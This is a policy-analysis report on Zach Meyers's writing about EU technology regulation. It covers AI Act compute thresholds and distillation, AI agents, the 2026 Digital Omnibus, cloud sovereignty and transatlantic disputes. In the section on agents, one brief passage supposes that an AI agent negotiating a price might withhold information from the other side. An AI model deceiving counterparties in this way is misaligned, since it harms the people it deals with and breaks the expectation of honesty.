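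They think the FLOP thresholds could become outdated in the same way. The thresholds are based on the assumptions that more computation in training makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. But developers now have other ways to improve a model, including better data, fine-tuning for particular tasks, and distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one.

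An invented example shows the difficulty. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A teacher with 500 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is well over the line for systemic risk. Now suppose another company trains a student with 20 billion parameters on one trillion tokens that the teacher has written:

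6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The student model used less than 0.3 per cent of the teacher's computation. The teacher used perhaps another 10²⁴ FLOP to generate the training text, but the total is still only about a ninth of the systemic-risk threshold. If the student can do nine-tenths of what the teacher can, including something dangerous, the risk has barely fallen, but the heaviest duties no longer apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, a distilled version counts as part of the original model if the original provider makes it, but not if an unrelated company does.

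The thresholds can also wrongly cover a large model that poses little danger. The Commission can individually designate a model below the threshold, so the Act is better prepared for distilled models than it would be with the threshold alone. But the Commission must first find out about such a model, and an automatic threshold is meant to make that search unnecessary.

Meyers and his co-authors suggest the number of users as an alternative. It favours no technology and reflects how many people are exposed. It seems a worse measure for the gravest risks, because one person with a capable model might cause a disaster. Nobody can reliably count the users of a model that anyone can download, either, and the number is zero until release, when some of the damage may already be unavoidable.

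Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 on the grounds that regulators can measure computation objectively and early, and outsiders can verify it. This makes it useful as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They accept that the filter would become less useful if larger models stopped being better. *Technology neutrality as a way to future-proof regulation*, an article on the AI Act in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, raises the wider problem that neutrality can conflict with protection from risk. If one technique causes most of the danger, a law that does not distinguish between techniques must either burden all of them or allow the dangerous one.

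Meyers and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that a technical criterion is legitimate if it tracks risk reasonably well, that specific rules are harder to game, and that general rules can be harder for small firms to apply. They expect the threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience, since few companies make models of this size and the Office could assess each one properly. That is a sensible solution, provided the Office has enough qualified staff.

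### Why AI agents fit the categories badly

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using software and other tools, without asking for instructions at each step. It is a complete system, so the rules for models do not cover it as such. But the rules for systems rely on a fixed purpose, which an agent may not have.

An AI agent in a company's personnel department might book a train, which the AI Act hardly regulates, then answer applicants' questions, which requires transparency, and then rank the applicants, which is high-risk. Its legal category changes with the task. The provider could apply the high-risk rules to everything the agent does, but then the strictest rules would also cover booking train tickets.

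Meyers and his co-authors see two further difficulties with the Act. It puts most duties on the provider, although the business using an agent sets its goals and decides which accounts it may open. It also requires "appropriate" accuracy, which assumes that there is a right answer. An agent negotiating a price may do better for its user by withholding information from the other side, and no accuracy test can determine whether it should.

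They conclude that regulators will have to rely more on monitoring, incident reports and supervised trials after release. In his own paper on growth, published the same month, Meyers predicts that agents will probably need more regulation. In the joint paper, they recommend first waiting to see how well contracts and market pressure control the risks. In November 2025, when most business agents were still pilot projects, waiting had few downsides. Agents are now ordinary commercial products, so the case for waiting is weaker.

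### The five recommendations

The paper extends neutrality to the whole "value chain", meaning everyone from the model's developer to the business that uses the finished product. The Act assumes a line from model to system to user. In practice models learn from one another, one product may combine several of them, and cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Microsoft's offer other companies' models by the dozen or the thousand. The authors make five recommendations:

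1. Lawmakers should set general principles for cooperation across the value chain, especially after release, and avoid fixing every participant's role in advance.
2. The AI Office should issue guidance on general-purpose AI systems, including agents, as they become more important, after watching how well existing duties, contracts and market incentives work.
3. Industry should create shared institutions for reporting incidents and risks.
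4. The AI Office should clarify the duties of companies that supply components for high-risk systems, so that fear of liability does not stop them from supplying.
5. The AI Office should reconsider the computing thresholds.

Amazon and Microsoft would welcome some of this, particularly looser roles and lighter duties for suppliers. But the authors also want everyone in the chain to share the information that others need to deal with a serious incident. Today the provider of a model below the systemic-risk threshold has no duty under the Act to report one, even if someone dies after using a product built on the model.

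The third recommendation is the weakest, because companies have little reason to publicise their own failures. The paper cites aviation as a model, but the American system it describes belongs to a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. That precedent supports the paper's fallback, in which the Commission steps in if industry does nothing. The fifth recommendation is awkward for Meyers, because the Commission would have to move the systemic-risk threshold using one of the powers he had asked it to use cautiously.

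### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025. Schnurr, not Meyers, wrote CERRE's blog post on the proposal that month. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council of member states approved it on 29 June. The final act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

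Its largest effect is to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as education and recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, so features that only add convenience no longer risk being classed as high-risk. Companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure it, and mid-sized companies get some of the relief that small ones already had. One change tightens the law by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and includes systems whose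 providers failed to take reasonable precautions against generating such material.

Several of these changes meet Meyers's concern about proportionality, and the delay follows from the problem with standards he had predicted. The changes only partly address his worry about the number of enforcers. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the text, mentions new enforcement powers for the AI Office, but national authorities keep much of the work, and the EU has not created the single digital enforcer he wants. The Commission also gains the power to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already protects people equally well. That could reduce duplication, but it gives investors one more thing to predict. The main changes concern dates, paperwork and bans, and leave the broader questions about agents and value chains for later.

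In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Meyers did not want cuts that deep. In November 2025 he argued for simplifying the rules while keeping them stable, because sudden changes penalise companies that have already paid to comply. The omnibus still penalised some companies in this way, because Parliament approved the postponement less than seven weeks before the original deadline, and any company that had prepared on time had spent its money earlier than necessary.

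## Technology sovereignty, transatlantic disputes and the media role

Most of the companies the DMA covers and most leading AI developers are American, so the EU regulates suppliers it also depends on. Technology sovereignty is Europe's ability to act without depending on foreign suppliers for essential technology. Meyers has argued since 2023 that shutting American companies out is a bad way to achieve it, though he has accepted more exceptions as American policy has become more hostile.

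### The argument over American cloud services

Cloud computing lets a business rent remote storage and computing power instead of buying its own machines. In early 2023 the EU's cybersecurity agency was drafting a security certificate for cloud services. France, Italy and Spain wanted to reserve its highest grade for companies "immune" from foreign law, which would probably have ruled out any provider headquartered outside the EU.

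They were concerned about the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement demand data from a cloud company even when the data is in Europe. American investigators can also go through European authorities under a treaty, but that typically takes ten months. EU data protection law generally forbids companies from complying with direct demands, so a provider that receives one may have to break either European or American law.

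In *Can the EU afford to drive out American cloud services?*, Meyers (2023) accepted that this was a real problem and not just an excuse for protectionism, but he thought excluding American providers would do Europe more harm than good. The largest providers can spread data over many data centres and spot new attacks early, so customers who left them might be better protected from American investigators but more vulnerable to criminals. European providers would also have less reason to cut prices. If one of them built a substantial business in America, it could fall under the CLOUD Act and lose its certificate at home. This last objection is his strongest, because it shows that the plan could hurt the companies it was meant to help.

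He suggested end-to-end encryption in some cases, since a provider that cannot read the data has nothing useful to hand over. This encryption suits storage better than software that has to read the data to work. Three weeks later he made the same case more briefly in *Like it or not, the EU needs American cloud services* (Encompass, 2023), adding that the US could help by amending its law, though he did not expect it to.

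By June 2025 Europeans had a bigger fear, which was that Donald Trump might order American companies to stop serving them altogether. In CEPA's *Decoupling From the US Cloud*, Meyers called the concern justified but gave three reasons not to favour European providers:

- Start-ups leave for America partly because businesses there adopt new technology faster. More European demand, even for American services, would give them a reason to stay.
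- Microsoft had promised to put its European data centres under a board of European nationals, to fight any shutdown order in court, and to arrange for local partners to take over if necessary.
- The American companies built computing capacity for their own global services and rented out the surplus cheaply. No European company has services on that scale.

Meyers described Microsoft's promises as "robust", which seems generous. A hospital that has lost its records cannot wait for a court ruling, and a local partner would have to keep Microsoft's software running without Microsoft. A year later, in July 2026, Meyers himself gave worrying examples of cut-offs in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (Meyers, 2026). He wrote that the US government had just barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models, and that American sanctions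 had cut off judges at the International Criminal Court from electronic payments.

### Four ways to depend less on America

*Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (Meyers, 2025), a CERRE paper from September 2025, is his fullest treatment of Europe's dilemma over foreign technology. Europe needs the best available technology to raise its productivity, and most of it is currently foreign. But if Europe only buys technology, it will fall further behind in making it. Meyers compares four approaches to the problem.

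| Approach | What Europe would do | Meyers's view |
|---|---|---|
| A full European "stack" | Build its own version of every layer, from networks and data centres to AI models and software | Unaffordable, and likely to need protection from foreign competition |
| Targeted alternatives | Support European suppliers in the few most sensitive areas | Necessary in places, at some cost to growth |
| Leads in new technologies | Develop products that other countries cannot do without | Best for growth, if Europe gets better at choosing projects and dropping failures |
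| Rules for foreign suppliers | Require safeguards and workable fallbacks | Probably cheaper, but does nothing for European industry in the long run |

He rejects the first and recommends a mix of the other three. Supporters of a full stack estimate it would cost €300 billion, while the Commission's proposed European Competitiveness Fund would spend about €55 billion on digital leadership.

Meyers asks policymakers to estimate both the likelihood and the cost of each threat. To use invented figures, if an American cloud shutdown would cost Europe €600 billion and had a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, the expected loss would be €6 billion a year. A €300 billion European stack, paid for over ten years, would cost €30 billion a year, five times the expected loss it might prevent. If the chance were 5 per cent, the expected loss would equal the annual cost of the stack. Nobody knows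 the true probability, so the exercise can't settle whether the stack is worth building. It also leaves out what the new European companies would earn, which is a large part of why their supporters want to build them.

Meyers criticises EU leaders for promising everything at once, so it is also a little awkward that he recommends three approaches out of four. In *Can digital sovereignty and European competitiveness be aligned?*, Meyers (2026) narrowed the choice by arguing that Europe should aim for a "minimum viable product" that works in an emergency in sensitive areas, and save its ambition for technologies where it could lead.

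### "European preference" and the case for European alternatives

A European preference is a rule that favours European suppliers when governments buy goods and services or grant subsidies. The Commission's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act would be one of the first laws to require it across the EU. In *The role of 'European preference' in Europe's economic strategy*, Meyers (2026) attached many conditions to the idea without rejecting it. He argued that governments should first decide what a preference is for, because measures that make supplies more secure usually make them more expensive, and that they should treat the extra cost as insurance and not expect growth from it. They should then apply the preference to specific activities, often count trading partners as "European", and leave decisions to people with technical and commercial expertise.

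He lists higher prices, worse products, retaliation and a more divided single market as drawbacks. Most public contracts already go to domestic bidders, so "buy European" could become "buy French" or "buy German" and produce national champions too small to compete abroad. He would prefer Europe to build on its strengths. The US and China depend almost entirely on the EU in dozens of areas, including lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips.

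Cristina Caffarra, the economist who wanted competition policy to support growth, replied the following month with Stefane Fermigier in EuroStack's *Manage the Dependency, or Build the Autonomy?*. EuroStack, a coalition of several hundred European businesses, has proposed, as an illustration, that European suppliers receive 25 per cent of the value of new public contracts, rising to 50 per cent by 2030. Caffarra and Fermigier argue that an economy running on other people's infrastructure loses the profits that would fund investment. They cite an estimate that European businesses pay €264 billion a year to cloud and software providers outside the EU.

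They also say European services are good enough and often cheaper. In April 2026 the Commission awarded a €180 million cloud contract to four European consortia after a competition that included Microsoft and Amazon. They think GAIA-X, a European cloud federation that Meyers cites as a warning, failed because it let the American and Chinese giants join.

Their best point is about procurement figures. Meyers reported that only about 5 per cent of EU public contracts go to companies registered outside the buyer's country. But a local reseller can win a contract and then deliver Microsoft's software, and that counts as a domestic purchase. Meyers's own article from July supports this point, since he puts member states' agreements with the large American cloud providers at €10.8 billion or more.

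The €264 billion figure is less reliable. EuroStack describes it as cloud revenue in one place and as cloud and software spending in another. Only the second can be right, because Meyers reports that the whole European cloud market is not expected to reach €200 billion until 2028. Both sides can cite the €180 million contract. European companies won it, but one of the four consortia relies on Google's technology, and the Commission found that no European bidder could avoid using hardware under non-European control.

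If European services are cheaper and just as good, it isn't obvious why they need a quota. Caffarra and Fermigier answer that governments wrote their tenders around American products, and that bundling and exit fees keep customers from switching. Meyers would deal with those fees through rules that make switching easier. Caffarra and Fermigier reply that people have recommended such rules for years, with no effect. This is their main disagreement, and who is right depends on how quickly the new switching rules work.

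They also complain that Amazon and Microsoft supported the CERRE paper. That is fair to mention, but several regulators also supported it, and some of EuroStack's members would profit from a quota.

### The Tech Sovereignty Package

The Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package in June 2026. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, governments would assess each public activity that uses the cloud and give it an "assurance level". The basic level would require the provider to keep data in the EU, and higher levels would require more independence from foreign countries. The Commission expects the law to exclude non-EU providers from between 1 and 10 per cent of government cloud contracts.

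Meyers welcomed the Commission's attempt to define technological sovereignty and its decision to leave most private purchasing alone, but he doubted that the package would do much for safety or growth. Ten per cent of the €10.8 billion in known agreements would be just over €1 billion, which is very little in a market of that size, and the rest of the economy would remain exposed. For the most sensitive work, European providers would have to show that no foreign country or company controls the development of any of their software, which few could do without a lot of effort. At the lower levels, he thought American companies might meet the rules more easily than smaller European ones.

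In 2023 Meyers opposed reserving the top certificate for European companies. In June 2025 he wanted sovereign cloud requirements only in narrow cases, "if they exist at all". By April 2026 he was citing sovereign cloud services for the most sensitive data as an example of what public bodies should buy.

### American pressure on EU rules

In *Why tech firms should not stoke transatlantic tensions*, published soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025, Meyers (2025) warned American technology companies against enlisting Trump to weaken EU law. He thought the European Parliament would refuse to repeal the laws, but that enforcement was vulnerable because the Commission is not an independent regulator. He expected a backlash in which governments would increasingly exclude American technology from sensitive contracts, even if they failed to create rivals to it.

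The cloud proposal fits that prediction on a small scale. It is only weak evidence that the companies' lobbying was to blame, because Virkkunen also cited the CLOUD Act, which is much older.

That July, Trump threatened the EU with 30 per cent tariffs. *In transatlantic trade talks* (Meyers, 2025) argued that digital rules should stay out of the negotiations. Many of Britain's supposed concessions were cosmetic, such as renaming its AI Safety Institute, and it still faced 10 per cent tariffs. Canada withdrew its digital services tax, and Trump threatened it with higher tariffs anyway. Meyers suggested that the EU offer things it had already decided to do, such as dropping its own plans for a digital tax. He also wanted real reforms, but for the sake of European growth.

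He also judged that technology was not an especially high priority for Trump, partly because the DMA fines on Apple and Meta had not seemed to attract the president's attention. That judgement did not last, and by January 2026 he was writing about American travel restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and threats against European technology companies, both in response to EU technology laws. If anything, these measures strengthen his case against concessions, because they suggest that no deal would have settled the dispute.

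*Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) examines American limits on exports of AI chips, a different kind of pressure. The Biden administration had planned stricter limits for Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states than for other EU countries. Trump dropped that plan, tightened controls on China, and then agreed to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips there in return for a share of the revenue. European governments cannot tell whether the controls are for security, industry or bargaining.

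The paper recommends regular talks, joint risk assessments and cooperation on older "legacy" chips, where both sides fear a flood of Chinese products. These steps are small but probably realistic. In *Reality bytes*, Meyers (2021) had also favoured focusing on areas where compromise was possible over attempting to agree common digital rules.

The author credit on the 2026 paper differs between editions, which matters to anyone quoting it. CERRE's title page names both authors, but the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published it under Calcara's name alone and attributes the contents only to him.

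### The Brussels effect

American companies care about EU rules partly because of the "Brussels effect", the spread of those rules beyond Europe because global companies adopt them everywhere. In *Ignore the nay-sayers*, Meyers (December 2023) was confident that this effect would continue despite Europe's slow growth, provided that the rules helped consumers and kept markets open. He thought that Britain and America might gain little from regulating AI lightly, and would do better to persuade Brussels to moderate its excesses.

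Thirteen months after he told readers in the first article to ignore the doubters, Meyers was more worried. In Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), he acknowledged that companies were increasingly withholding new services from Europeans, and that Britain and America were deliberately taking a different approach to AI. According to its title, the EU "will only have itself to blame" if the effect fades. He still thought Europe was too important to avoid, since it took about 30 per cent of the world's services imports, according to CER's edition.

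*The Death of the Brussels Effect* (Zuleeg, 2025), published twelve days later, was much gloomier. Fabian Zuleeg, who heads the European Policy Centre in Brussels, thought events in America were ending an effect that Europe's declining economic weight had already weakened. The import figure shows that companies want to sell in Europe, but this does not really rebut his argument, because a software company can follow European rules there and keep its old practices everywhere else. The figure also doesn't show whether other governments will copy EU laws. Britain, Japan and South Korea passed laws resembling the DMA, but CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* describes all three as having since narrowed their approach.

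### Articles, broadcasts and quotations

Meyers often turns his research papers into articles for a wider audience. The two cloud articles from March 2023 make largely the same argument, and his January 2026 article for Encompass, a website on European affairs, condenses CERRE's sovereignty paper. His publication list therefore contains fewer separate arguments than its length suggests, and its length does not measure his influence.

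The Centre for European Reform lists an article on Brexit's harm to British innovation that Meyers wrote with John Springford for Times Higher Education in November 2022. In Politico on 31 January 2023, he found "a whiff of hypocrisy" in the EU's complaints about American subsidies for electric cars. He wrote about Microsoft and Activision for City AM in August 2023. That October, he criticised Breton in Euractiv for putting public pressure on social networks over disinformation about the Israel-Hamas conflict.

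In a 12 June 2023 letter to the Financial Times, Meyers responded to a columnist's claim that entrepreneurs would avoid Britain if its competition authority stopped large technology companies from buying start-ups. According to the Centre for European Reform, the letter's headline was that the authority's toughness "should reassure MPs".

He has discussed both trade and technology on air. In February 2023 he discussed EU-US trade talks on CGTN Europe, part of China's state broadcaster, and sanctions against Russia on the BBC's World Business Report. According to the Centre for European Reform, the American radio programme The World interviewed him in August 2024 about a US ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly in search.

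When a newspaper quotes Meyers as an expert, as the Financial Times did on the Microsoft case, the reporter chooses which of his remarks to print.
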